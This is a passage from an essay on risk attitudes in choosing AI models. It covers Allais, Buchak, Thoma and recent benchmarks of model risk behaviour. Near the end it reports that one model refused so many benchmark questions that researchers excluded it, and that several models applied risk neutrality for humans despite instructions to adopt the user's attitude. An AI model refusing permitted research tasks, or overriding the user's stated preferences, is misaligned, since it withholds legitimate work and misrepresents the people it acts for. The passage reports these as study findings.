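The function is 0 until p reaches 1 − a, so improvements only among the better answers do not count, and then rises in a straight line to 1. For the worst half, w(0.7) is 0.4 and V's CVaR is 5 + 0.4 × 90 = 41. Averaging the worst half of V's answers directly gives the same result, since they consist of 30 percentage points of 5s and 20 of 95s. For the worst tenth, w(0.7) is 0 and V's CVaR is 5. S has a CVaR of 60 at every level, and V's is higher only when a exceeds about 77%.

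CVaR can violate independence without producing Allais's full reversal. When CVaR averages the worst tenth of outcomes, the steady model leads 70 to 63 in the firm's routine job, but the two models tie at 0 in the hard job. No value of a makes the firm strictly prefer the steady model for the routine job and the erratic one for the hard job. A firm that wants to make Allais's choices therefore needs a weighting function with a different shape.

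*Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth, 2025) describes a larger family of measures that contains CVaR, rank-dependent utility and value at risk. The weighting function for value at risk jumps from 0 to 1 at a single probability, so value at risk gives the score at one point in the ranking and ignores how bad the answers below it are. Some members measure only spread. For example, the weighting function p − p² gives the Gini deviation, which is half the average gap between the scores of two independent answers.

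V's Gini deviation is 0.21 × 90 = 18.9. Subtracting it from V's mean of 68 gives 49.1, the value under the squared function. The same subtraction works for any model because p² = p − (p − p²). Someone who squares probabilities therefore values a model at its average score minus half the average gap between the scores of two of its answers.

Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean instead can violate stochastic dominance. A model that scores 10 nine times out of ten and 100 otherwise has a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 27. The difference is −8, so it ranks below a model that always scores 10, even though it never scores lower. Under the squared function, the first model is worth 10.9, because the chance of scoring 100 still raises its value.

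### Separating the weights from the utility function

We cannot always tell from a cautious user's choices whether they have a curved utility function or a curved weighting function. Suppose one user has square-root utility and does not distort probabilities, while another has utility equal to score and squares probabilities. Both would exchange a probability p of a perfect answer, with a useless one otherwise, for a sure score of 100p², which is 49 when p is 70%. But they disagree about V, whose worst score is 5 instead of 0. The first user values it at about 56 and the second at 49.1.

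In 1996, Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published a way to measure utility without first knowing the weights. Suppose model A scores 36 or 4, and model B scores 0 or some higher number, with equal probability in each case. The researcher asks how high that number must be for B to be as good as A, then replaces A's 36 with the answer and asks again.

| User | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
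| Ranks models by average score | 40 | 44 |
| Square-root utility, undistorted probabilities | 64 | 100 |
| Utility equal to score, squared probabilities | 48 | 60 |

In both questions, the increase in the top score makes up for the same drop from 4 to 0, with the same probabilities and ranks, so the two increases must be worth the same to the user. The square-root user needs 28 extra points in the first question and 36 in the second, so extra points are worth less to them at higher scores. The user who squares probabilities needs 12 each time, so their utility is proportional to score over this range.

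Once the researcher knows a user's utility function, they can calculate the weight from the sure score that the user values as much as a gamble. Both users value a 70% chance of 100 the same as a sure 49. For the square-root user, a score of 49 has 7/10 of the utility of a perfect answer, so w(0.7) is 0.7. For the other user, it has 49/100 of the utility, so w(0.7) is 0.49. The researcher can find the rest of the weighting function by repeating the question at other probabilities.

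Tversky and Kahneman instead estimated utility and weights together. In three sessions, their 25 graduate students compared each gamble with seven sure amounts and then with a second, finer set, which gave an estimate of the gamble's certainty equivalent. The researchers assumed a formula for each function and fitted both to the answers. They acknowledged that this makes it hard to test the theory separately from the formulas. The answers were also noisy, with an average correlation of only 0.55 between participants' valuations of the same gamble in different sessions.

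Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address the noise with a method in which people choose between two options at a time. The method starts with a list of candidate weighting functions and gives each the same probability. After each choice, it updates the probabilities, allowing for mistakes, and uses the answers so far to select the next question. Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the method converges on the right candidate almost exponentially fast as the number of questions grows.

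However, the method does not estimate the curvature of utility. If the questions involved only gambles between a useless answer and a better one, the responses could not distinguish the square-root user from the one who squares probabilities. A researcher using the method would attribute the square-root user's caution to probability weighting and wrongly conclude that this user violates independence.

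## Can it be rational to violate independence?

A formula that reproduces the firm's reversal does not show that the reversal is reasonable. According to Mongin, Allais meant his examples to describe how a rational person might choose, not to predict what most people do. Lara Buchak defends such choices as rational. Her critics reply that anyone who follows her theory will plan badly, or that expected utility theory can handle the same preferences if we describe the outcomes in more detail.

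### A third attitude beside belief and value

Buchak holds that decision theory is about choosing means to one's ends, and that each person may judge for themselves how much risk to accept in pursuing those ends. Two firms can agree on how much every answer is worth and how likely each model is to produce it, but disagree about whether to secure an acceptable answer or try for a brilliant one.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that this attitude to risk is as recognisable in people's preferences as their utilities and probabilities. The improvements a person treats as equal trades reveal their utilities, and the events they would rather bet on reveal their probabilities. Their attitude to risk is revealed by how much better a gamble's other results must be to compensate them for a worse best result. To resist her argument, a defender of expected utility has to deny that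 individuals have anything left to decide once they have settled their values and probabilities.

The philosopher James M. Joyce thinks people make the Allais choices because they overvalue losses, and because the wording of a problem changes what they regard as a loss. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) accepts that some people choose this way and cites a small study of health outcomes by Adam Oliver. Of its 38 participants, 14 showed the Allais pattern, and seven of those gave reasons for both choices. Two of the seven gave reasons that fit Buchak's explanation, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three mixed them.

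She also cites 1968 experiments in which Kenneth MacCrimmon asked people which of two written arguments was more logical. About 40% made Allais's choices in each of two experiments, but 80% preferred Allais's reasoning in one and 50% in the other. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants endorsed the opposing principle when they saw it as a general rule, so what people endorse on reflection seems to depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

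### A plan that the firm abandons

That opposing principle is Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a result that both options share should not affect the choice between them. It concerns events, whereas independence concerns probabilities. Mongin notes that the two conditions are not mathematically equivalent, although participants at the 1952 Paris conference often treated them as the same. The firm's reversal violates both conditions.

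The main argument for the principle concerns planning. Suppose the firm in the routine job learns, before choosing a model, whether the request is one of the 11 on which the models differ. As before, its utility is the score divided by 100 and its weighting function is w(p) = p².

| What the firm knows | Value of the steady model | Value of the erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the request yet | 0.700 | 0.689 |
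| The request is one of the 89 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| The request is one of the 11 | 0.700 | (10/11)² = 0.826 |

At the outset the firm plans to use the steady model. If the request turns out to be one of the 89, the choice of model makes no difference. If it is one of the 11, the firm will prefer the erratic model. The firm therefore knows from the start that it will abandon its plan whenever the choice matters. This violates dynamic consistency, which requires people to carry out the plan they judged best unless something happens that the plan did not allow for. A firm that averages utilities is consistent, because it prefers the erratic model both before it learns that the request is one of the 11 (0.723 to 0.700) and afterward (0.909 to 0.700).

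The preference changes because the news increases the weight of the brilliant answers relative to their probability. Before the news, they have a 10% chance and a weight of 1%. Afterwards, they have a 91% chance and a weight of 83%. The useless answer's weight is about twice its probability both before and after the news.

A firm that ignores this problem can lose money for nothing. Suppose it holds a contract for the erratic model and pays a small fee to switch to the steady one. If it then learns that the request is one of the 11, it pays again to switch back. If the request is one of the 89, both models would have given the same answer. Either way, the firm gets the answer it would have had under the first contract, but has paid at least one fee. Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose this way, with no thought for one's earlier or later preferences. She denies that having the preferences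 is irrational, because a firm can have them and still choose sensibly.

### What it costs to escape the argument

The firm could keep to its plan. Decision theorists call this resolute choice, and a resolute firm never pays for pointless switches. But when the request is one of the 11, the firm has to use the steady model even though it values the erratic one more highly (0.826 against 0.700). A defender of resolute choice must deny that people should always pick what looks best at the time. Buchak finds this most natural if the agent is a single being extended over time, who chooses a whole course of action once.

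Alternatively, the firm could foresee that it will change its mind and plan accordingly, which theorists call sophisticated choice. If it learns the type of request, it will choose the erratic model whenever the choice matters, a prospect worth 0.689. If it doesn't, it will use the steady model, worth 0.700. So it refuses the information even when it is free, and would give up as much as 1.1 points on every answer to avoid it. Someone who maximises expected utility never has this kind of reason to refuse free information, since they can always ignore it.

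Rachael Briggs makes the refusal look worse by adding a reward for accepting the information. In the firm's case, suppose the news comes with a credit worth half a point of score. The sophisticated firm still refuses, because the erratic model plus the credit is worth only 0.694. But it could have had 0.705 for certain by accepting the news and keeping the steady model. Briggs concludes that the firm chooses a strategy that is worse than another available strategy, whatever happens.

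Buchak replies that the better strategy is not open to a sophisticated chooser. At the start, the firm can accept or refuse the news, but it cannot also fix its later choice. She compares the firm's earlier and later selves to two people with different information. If one person decides whether to accept the news and another then chooses the model, both can act sensibly and still get a result that both consider worse than one they could have reached together. Briggs answers that a strategy can be available even if the firm cannot choose all of it at any single moment, since the firm can take each step.

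Buchak thinks that this answer mixes two views of what an agent is. If the later self is like another person, nobody is responsible for the poor joint result, but if the two selves form one agent who is responsible for it, that agent should keep to its plan. She accepts, as a drawback of her theory, that its defenders cannot combine sophisticated choice with the view that rationality applies to a person's choices over time. Her reply is a fair defence against the charge of inconsistency, but it does not make ignorance more useful to the firm. A firm that can sign a binding contract for the steady model need not refuse the news, so the problem is serious only when commitment is impossible or expensive.

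Machina rejects an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that once the firm knows the request is one of the 11, the other 89 possibilities no longer matter. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes his objection that this assumption is a version, extended over time, of the separability that people with Allais's preferences already reject. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* describes his alternative, in which people derive their later preferences from their original ones and take into account the risks they have already borne. A firm that does this still compares 0.700 with 0.689 after the news, so unlike the resolute firm, it has no contrary preference to overcome.

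The drawback of Machina's theory is that possibilities which can no longer happen affect what a firm should do. Suppose one firm reaches the 11 requests from the routine job and another reaches them from the hard job. Both choose between the same two models, with the same chances of each answer, but on Machina's theory the first should use the steady model and the second the erratic one. Defenders of independence find this absurd. Defenders of Machina have to say that having escaped a useless answer is still a reason to take risks, and that having missed an acceptable one is still a reason to avoid them.

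### Bets taken one at a time

A related argument tries to show that people who violate independence miss certain profits. Joyce imagines Jacob, who values money in proportion to its amount and squares probabilities. One bookmaker offers to sell him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 with probability 0.3. A second offers to buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. If Jacob judges each offer separately, he will pay at most 9 cents to buy the bet and will want at least 51 cents to sell it, so he rejects both offers and misses a certain profit of 40 cents.

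Buchak replies that Jacob should judge the two bets together. If he knows that the second offer is coming, his best plan is to accept both, so he should buy the first bet. If he does not know, he may miss the profit, but he never rejects a sure gain that he can see. Joyce's argument works only if people must value each bet without regard to what else they hold or expect, and Buchak denies that they must. However, her answer makes Jacob's attitude to one offer depend on his forecast of the next.

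### Can violators value the parts of a gamble?

Briggs's other objection is practical. People usually simplify a decision by grouping possibilities and giving each group a single value, and someone who follows Buchak's theory often cannot do this. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, give an example, adapted here to model scores. A model scores 0, 50 or 100 with equal probability, which a user who squares probabilities values at 27.8. If the user first values the two lower scores on their own, as an even chance of 0 or 50, they are worth 12.5. Replacing both scores with 12.5 then gives the model a value of only 22.2. A user who averages scores gets 50 either way.

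Buchak replies that the user can still group outcomes that are next to each other in the ranking. In the example, the two lower scores together are equivalent to a sure score of 18.75. This value stays the same if the top score changes, as long as the top score remains the highest and keeps the same probability. The user cannot group the best and worst scores in this way, because their joint value depends on the score between them. Together they are equivalent to a sure 25 if the middle score is 50, but to a sure 32.5 if it is 80.

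In Briggs's example, someone is deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Every cursed yogurt is worse than every uncursed one, so Buchak can group the possibilities by curse but not by topping. She thinks this is right, since the curse matters more. Her reply is less reassuring for someone buying a language model, because the natural groups there are kinds of task or departments of a company, and most of them contain both good and bad answers.

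Briggs presents this as a drawback of the theory, not as proof that its followers are irrational. To prove irrationality from it, a critic would have to show that each part of a gamble has a value apart from the whole. Buchak denies this, because whether a part adds to the risk or offsets it depends on the other parts.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2015) argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. His method treats a brilliant answer from the erratic model as a different outcome from a brilliant answer under another option. Each outcome's new utility is the total contribution that outcomes of equal value make to the option under Buchak's formula, divided by their total probability.

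In the routine job, the erratic model's brilliant answers contribute 0.01 to its value and have a probability of 0.10, so each gets a new utility of 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.10. Its acceptable answers get about 0.763 and its useless one gets 0. The ordinary expected utility is then 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.763, or 0.689, the same value that the squared weighting function gave. Reassigning every option's utilities this way makes the firm an expected utility maximiser, and its reversal no longer counts as a violation of independence.

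Buchak had argued that redescriptions of this kind are either inconsistent or so flexible that they could fit almost any preferences. She concedes that Pettigrew avoids both problems, but objects that his new utilities do not measure anything recognisable. In the routine job, they rank the brilliant answer below the acceptable one. The order also depends on where zero is set on the original scale, though that choice should make no difference. If the firm counts an acceptable answer as 0, a brilliant one as 0.30 and a useless one as −0.70, its preferences stay the same, but Pettigrew's method now gives the brilliant answer 0.03 and the acceptable one 0, which reverses their order.

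The objection has force against anyone who thinks that utility reflects how much a person values an outcome. Pettigrew's defenders must deny that utility has to reflect this, and treat the new numbers as a way of representing choices. Even if they succeed, they do not show that the firm should change its mind. Pettigrew's redescription makes the reversal rational, but someone who ranks outcomes by score alone still cannot reproduce the reversal.

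Pettigrew also argues that the value a person gives an option should be a good estimate of how it will turn out. Consider two bets, one paying 100 on heads and the other 100 on tails, both paying nothing otherwise. An expected utility maximiser values each at 50, while someone who squares probabilities values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second, so the second person's estimates are worse either way.

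Buchak rejects the premise that an option's value is an estimate of this sort. She thinks it is a judgement of how well the option serves a person's aims compared with the alternatives, and that someone who cares most about bad results also cares more about errors about them. But she accepts that people who follow her theory cannot see themselves as estimating values accurately in the ordinary sense. The objection is still weaker than the argument about planning, because the errors it identifies do not lead anyone to choose a worse option.

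### When the guaranteed answer is not a guarantee

Thoma and Weisberg question whether Buchak's theory captures the Allais choices that motivate it. A million dollars is itself a gamble, because it may lead to a happy life or be lost to illness or a lawsuit. Since grouping outcomes can change what her theory recommends, Buchak requires people to apply it to final outcomes, which specify everything they care about.

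Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize with a bell curve of possible life outcomes. They centre the curves at utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, and give each a standard deviation of 0.2. With squared probabilities, the supposedly safe million is now worth 0.887 and the gamble 0.900, so Allais's preference for safety disappears. Raising the exponent above 2 to represent more caution does not restore the full pattern, because the preference between the two long shots flips before the safe million overtakes the gamble. A standard deviation of 0.1 allows the pattern, but only for someone almost perfectly certain that a life with the extra million will turn out better than an ordinary life without it.

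The same thing can happen to the firm. Suppose an answer scoring 70 is worth either 50 or 90 to the client, with equal probability. The steady model is then worth 60 in the routine job and the erratic one about 61, so the firm prefers the erratic model in both jobs. The steady model now guarantees only 50, and the erratic model's brilliant answers give it a 54.5% chance of a result worth at least 90, compared with 50% for the steady model.

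Buchak offers two replies. The first adjusts the assumptions. She suggests that $5 million may be only 1.3 times as valuable as $1 million, and that money mainly makes the worst lives less likely instead of narrowing the whole range. With lopsided curves that reflect this, squaring the probabilities produces Allais's choices without requiring near-certainty. She admits these assumptions are speculative. Her second reply is that people in a thought experiment should treat the prizes as final outcomes. If a real million is too risky for Allais's reasoning to apply, her theory is right not to recommend his choices there.

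The second reply preserves her claim that the reasoning is coherent, but the reasoning then applies to fewer cases. Thoma and Weisberg object that if people may choose how finely to describe the outcomes, the theory's recommendations will depend on the description they choose. A defender of the firm's reversal must either deny that the firm should look beyond the score or show that an acceptable answer nearly guarantees a good result. This dispute doesn't support expected utility theory, since the reversal would violate it under either description.

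### Rabin's theorem and small gambles

Buchak also appeals to Rabin's argument that diminishing value cannot explain ordinary caution about small sums. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, Rabin (2000) assumes only that more money is always better and that each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before. On these assumptions, an expected utility maximiser who turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any amount, however large.

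Turning down the small bet means that the next $11 are worth no more than the last $10, so each of those 11 dollars is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each of the 10 below. The person also turns down the bet when they are $11 richer, so the average falls by the same factor again, and so on. Once they are $220 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than 15% of what it was, and once they are $880 richer, less than 1/2,000. The total value of unlimited gains is therefore at most 110 times that of one of the 10 dollars just below the person's present wealth. Dollars become more valuable at the same rate as wealth falls, so losing $100 is at least 149 times as bad as losing one of those 10 dollars. This person must therefore refuse any 50-50 bet that risks $100, however large the prize.

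The person with 100 invoices illustrates the same problem. Their utility function, 1 − e^(−x/100), made them only moderately cautious about model V. But if x counts all the invoices processed over a year, they would refuse a gamble with an even chance of 70 fewer invoices processed or any number more, even with 100,000 already done. The problem does not affect the person who wants a summary of a report, because going from 60 to 95 adds little to that summary however much they have gained from other answers.

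Expected utility theorists can deny that people value final wealth. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Schechter (2006) reports that James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj reply this way, arguing that the problem arises only if utility depends on wealth and not on income. If someone values each gain or loss separately, their refusal of the small bet need not be explained by the shape of a utility function over their total wealth. The defender then has to explain why a rational person should value $100 of income differently from $100 already in the bank.

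Rabin attributes caution about small bets to loss aversion and to narrow framing, the habit of judging each risk in isolation. Many people would reject an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200, as a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson did. But almost anyone would accept 100 such bets together, which gain $5,000 on average and have a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money. Someone who is offered one bet a day and judges each in isolation may reject all 100.

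Narrow framing weakens Rabin's theorem as support for Buchak. If people reject small bets only because they overlook their other risks, a defender of expected utility can call the refusals mistakes and keep the curved utility function for large sums. The theorem would then count against expected utility as a description of behaviour, but not as a standard of rationality. Buchak's defenders must deny that the refusals are mistakes if they want to use the theorem against expected utility as a standard of rationality.

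Her theory also needs narrow framing to explain many of them. Safra and Segal's *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (2008) shows that arguments like Rabin's also apply to alternatives to expected utility. Someone who values every dollar equally and squares probabilities rejects an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 if the rest of their wealth is certain, because they value the bet at −$47.50. But if their wealth next year is equally likely to be at any of 11 levels, each at least $210 from the next, the bet adds so little to the overall spread that it raises the value of their whole position by about 23 cents, and they should accept it.

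## Should risk be judged for one user or for all users together?

A provider that runs a model for millions of people carries many risks at once, so variation in outputs that worries a single user may hardly matter to the provider. Johanna Thoma's moral proxy problem is the question of whose point of view should count when designers decide how an artificial agent treats risk.

### The rescue centre and the self-driving car

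Thoma describes artificial agents as moral proxies, which decide on behalf of people because they cannot be morally responsible themselves. An agent might stand in for the person who would otherwise have made the decision, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or for someone who controls many agents at once, such as a designer or regulator.

In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody, an average of 1.5. Every life counts equally, so diminishing value gives no reason to send the team to the first accident. Thoma still thinks that many people would do so on reflection, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. A risk-neutral centre would send the team to the second accident even if the chance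 of saving three people were only 34%.

In another example, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average (0.002 against 0.003), but Thoma expects many people to stay in lane to rule out killing two. Both examples involve pure risk aversion, since the cautious choice has lower expected value.

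The choices look different to someone setting a policy for many cases. If the rescue centre faces 100 independent choices, always going to the first accident saves 100 people, while always going to the second saves 150 on average. The second policy saves fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer of the rescues succeed, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2,300. Over 100,000 independent lane decisions, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes about 200, with only a 0.7% chance that changing lanes kills more than 250. Thoma concludes that a designer or regulator should make the agents risk neutral, because that policy is almost certain to turn out better overall.

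Both answers have drawbacks. If agents follow their users' attitudes, reasonable people can go on disagreeing about risk, but more people will almost certainly die. Thoma thinks it would be unfair to blame designers for those deaths if their job was to represent users. If agents follow the aggregate view, companies or governments take control of decisions that individuals used to make. Users may then have to live with the memory of an outcome caused by a choice they would have rejected. Appeals to cooperation cannot persuade them either, because the cases are independent and no user's own prospects improve when other people's agents take more risk. In a shorter article on the dilemma, Thoma says the right answer may vary with context.

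### Samuelson's bet

The rescue centre's choice has the same structure as a bet that Paul Samuelson's colleague refused, which gave him an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Compared with saving one person for certain, choosing the second accident gives an even chance of saving two more people or one fewer. The colleague was willing to take 100 such bets together, for much the same reason that Thoma gives for neutrality. Samuelson argued in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that nobody who maximises expected utility can accept the series if they would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach during it.

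The proof is easiest to follow backwards from the last bet. Whatever happened in the first 99 bets, the colleague would rather not take the hundredth, and so prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, the colleague prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to taking none. The high probability of finishing ahead does not make the series worth taking, because the colleague also has to consider how bad the rare losses would be.

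A provider could be in the same position. Suppose it applies the utility function 1 − e^(−x/100) to the total score of all its users' answers. Model V, which scores 95 with probability 0.7 and 5 otherwise, then has a certainty equivalent of about 58.7 points per user, however many independent users there are, so the provider prefers model S, which scores 60 every time. With a million users, it would turn down an almost certain gain of about eight million points.

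But the theorem does not apply to every cautious provider. Samuelson warned that a person may find a long series of bets acceptable if they would accept single bets at higher incomes. Suppose a provider values the total score at its square root. It prefers S for one user, but for two users it prefers V, by 11.24 to 10.95. Its caution about one answer disappears as the total grows, so it can obey the independence axiom and still agree with Thoma when there are enough users.

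People who reject independence can also resist Samuelson's argument. Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* shows that the proof depends on a principle called event-wise dominance. It says that if someone divides the possibilities into events and finds one option at least as good as another given each event, and better given some, they must prefer that option overall. This is close to Savage's sure-thing principle, which defenders of Allais's choices already reject. Stefánsson adds a reason to reject event-wise dominance in this case. Refusing the hundredth bet is not better in every possible outcome, because the colleague would be better off taking it whenever it wins.

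Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) uses the example to argue against Buchak's theory. Someone who values every dollar equally and squares probabilities values a single bet at −$25 and a package of 100 at about $4,005, and would accept any package of three or more. But people face small risks throughout their lives. If they consider these risks together and keep to their plans, Buchak's theory recommends nearly the same choices as risk neutrality. Her defenders can reply that people may consider each choice separately, but then the theory's advice depends on how people divide up their decisions.

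The same reasoning brings frequent users closer to the provider's view. A user who squares probabilities values one answer from V at 49.1 but the average of 100 independent answers at about 65.7, and so prefers V to S in the second case. The two views therefore conflict most when a decision is rare for each user but common for the provider, as with crashes in self-driving cars.

### Failures that users share

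Thoma's near-certainty about the total depends on the cases being independent, which both examples stipulate. If each answer has variance s² and any two answers have correlation r, the variance of the average of n answers is

s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but the first stays the same. V's scores have a standard deviation of about 41 points, so even a small correlation leaves a lot of variation in the average.

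| Number of users | Standard deviation of V's average score, r = 0 | Standard deviation, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 9.2 |

Random token sampling affects each user's answers mostly independently, but users of the same model also share its weaknesses. A faulty update or a gap in the training data can spoil many answers at once. Suppose a provider must commit to V before knowing whether it will answer 60% or 80% of requests brilliantly, and considers both equally likely. Given that uncertainty, any two users' scores have a correlation of about 0.05. With enough users, the average score will be very close to either 59 or 77, so V has an even chance of doing slightly worse than S.

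This risk may still be worth taking. A provider that squares probabilities values an even chance of 59 or 77 at 63.5, which is more than S's 60. If the success rate were equally likely to be 40% or 100%, V's overall mean would still be 68, but the average across users would be about 41 or 95. The same provider would value that gamble at 54.5 and choose S. A shared weakness therefore matters more the further it can pull the average below the safe alternative. It also matters more the longer it lasts, because faults that come and go will partly cancel out over a year.

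The rescue centre's near-certainty depends just as much on the cases being independent. Suppose the chance of success at the second accident is equally likely to be 30% in all 100 cases or 70% in all 100. The average chance is still 50%, but the risk of saving fewer than 100 people rises from 1 in 2,300 to about 39%. With more cases, the risk of saving fewer than one person per case would approach 50%, because a 30% success rate saves an average of only 0.9 people per case.

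### Adding up what users value

Even when answers are independent, the provider has to decide whether to add up scores or the value users get from them. Suppose a million users send one request each and value an answer at the square root of its score. S gives them a total value of about 7.75 million, while V gives them about 7.49 million, with a standard deviation of only about 3,400. V will therefore almost certainly produce less total value than S, despite a higher average score. The provider should choose S because each user gets only their own answer, and a brilliant answer for one person does not make up for a useless one for another.

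This result is consistent with Thoma's argument, which supports neutrality about value rather than score. The harder case is a million people like the one with 100 invoices, for whom every point is worth the same. The total value to them is eight million points higher with V than with S. But if they have the exponential kind of pure risk aversion, each values V at about 59 and prefers S, so a provider that chooses V to maximise the total overrides every user's preference.

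Someone equally likely to be any of the four victims has a 25% chance of rescue if the rescue centre always goes to the first accident, and a 37.5% chance if it always goes to the second. Rescue is all or nothing, so anyone who cares only about surviving should prefer the higher chance, however cautious they are. Here the risk-neutral policy improves each person's prospects as well as the total. The aggregate argument is therefore more convincing for the rescue centre than for graded answers that each user receives alone.

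Samuelson's remarks on insurance suggest a partial remedy. An insurer that covers twice as many ships can also lose twice as much, and its owners become safer only when more people share the risk. An AI provider could spread risk in a similar way by using everyone's fees to refund users who receive useless answers. Refunds would help when money can make up for the failure, as it might for an error in an invoice but not for a missed diagnosis.

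### Copying a user's attitude or offering fixed settings

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two designs for agents that act for a user. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk. This suits an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in the user's name, because other people will treat its choices as the user's own. With an off-the-shelf tool, developers choose the attitude to risk, and users pick the tool whose track record they like.

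Which design is better depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. If the client was cautious only to make sure of having enough money, they have lost nothing, and a tool with a better strategy could suit them. If they also object to anyone taking such gambles with their savings, the adviser has deprived them of something they value, whatever the result, and they need a proxy.

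Developers can also combine the designs, for example by letting an agent learn its user's attitude to risk but excluding reckless attitudes, or by starting from a default that each user can adjust slightly. Clatterbuck and colleagues offer investment funds as a model for fixed settings. In one hypothetical comparison covering 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one, but the largest loss was 14% in the conservative portfolio and 44% in the aggressive one. A developer of travel agents could publish how many flights each version misses and how long its users wait at airports. Proxies are harder to document this way because each one behaves differently.

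If a developer doesn't know a user's attitude to risk, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious reasonable one. In her example, a carpool driver who discovers broken seatbelts needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle counts the harm of exposing people to worse outcomes but ignores the harm of depriving them of better ones. Either wrong default can do more harm, depending on the user. Someone who ranks models by average score loses 8 points per answer if given S. If given V, the square-root user loses the equivalent of about 4 points, while someone who squares probabilities loses about 11.

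### What attitudes do models themselves display?

A proxy agent must be able to adopt another person's caution, and some current models show little sign of doing so. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to choose between a sure number of tokens, which were abstract points with no stated use, and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. They varied the sure amount to find each model's certainty equivalent, and asked it to choose for itself, for another AI or for a human whose preferences it had to estimate. Because the sure amounts rose in steps of one, a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 indicates risk neutrality.

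| Model | Choosing for itself | For another AI | For a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.86 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The first five models in the table were more cautious for a human than for themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol and the three models not shown made no meaningful distinction. Most people are somewhat risk averse, so a model that is risk neutral when choosing for a person probably misrepresents their preferences. In effect, it applies the risk attitude that Thoma thinks suits a designer, even when its instructions ask for the user's. The abstract tokens gave models little information about the stakes, but GPT-5.6 Sol was no more cautious when each token was worth $10 to the person.

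A model that makes risk-neutral choices in a small test may not do so elsewhere. When the average value of a dollar gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutrality to giving up about 8% of that value for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up about 10% to about 24%. Context also mattered, especially for Claude Opus 5, which was strongly cautious in six of 13 realistic scenarios. When asked to invest a teachers' pension fund, it argued that a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. This argument relies on the diminishing value of money and need not involve pure risk aversion.

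Mikaelson and colleagues found that most newer models were closer to risk neutrality than their predecessors. The older models had usually calculated the average correctly but then let details of the scenario override it, so better arithmetic does not explain the change. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. Because every gamble had even odds, the tests cannot show whether models weight probabilities unevenly or make Allais's choices.

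In another experiment, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people tasks in flying a drone, triaging patients and investing money. To separate caution from perceived danger, they compared each decision with the danger that the model or person had reported. Five of the models kept nearly the same order from most cautious to boldest across the tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

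The six models' risk attitudes covered only a narrow part of the human range. The small sample may partly explain this, since six models will usually span a narrower range than 100 people. Even so, very cautious or very bold users would not have found a close match among these models and would have needed a developer to adjust one for them.

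## When do repeated attempts make variation useful or harmful?

If every answer is either right or wrong and the user gets only one, variation between runs adds nothing to the comparison between models. The model with the higher success rate is more likely to give a right answer, so it stochastically dominates the other. Every theory that respects stochastic dominance therefore ranks models by success rate, however cautious or bold the user is. The variance of the result is p(1 − p), which depends only on the success rate p. A model that succeeds half the time has a higher variance than one that succeeds 10% of the time, but that is no reason to prefer the second.

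This doesn't hold when a third outcome is possible, such as a partly correct answer or "I don't know". It also fails when users receive several answers, because the outcome for each user then depends on how often those answers succeed or fail together.

### Two agents with the same success rate

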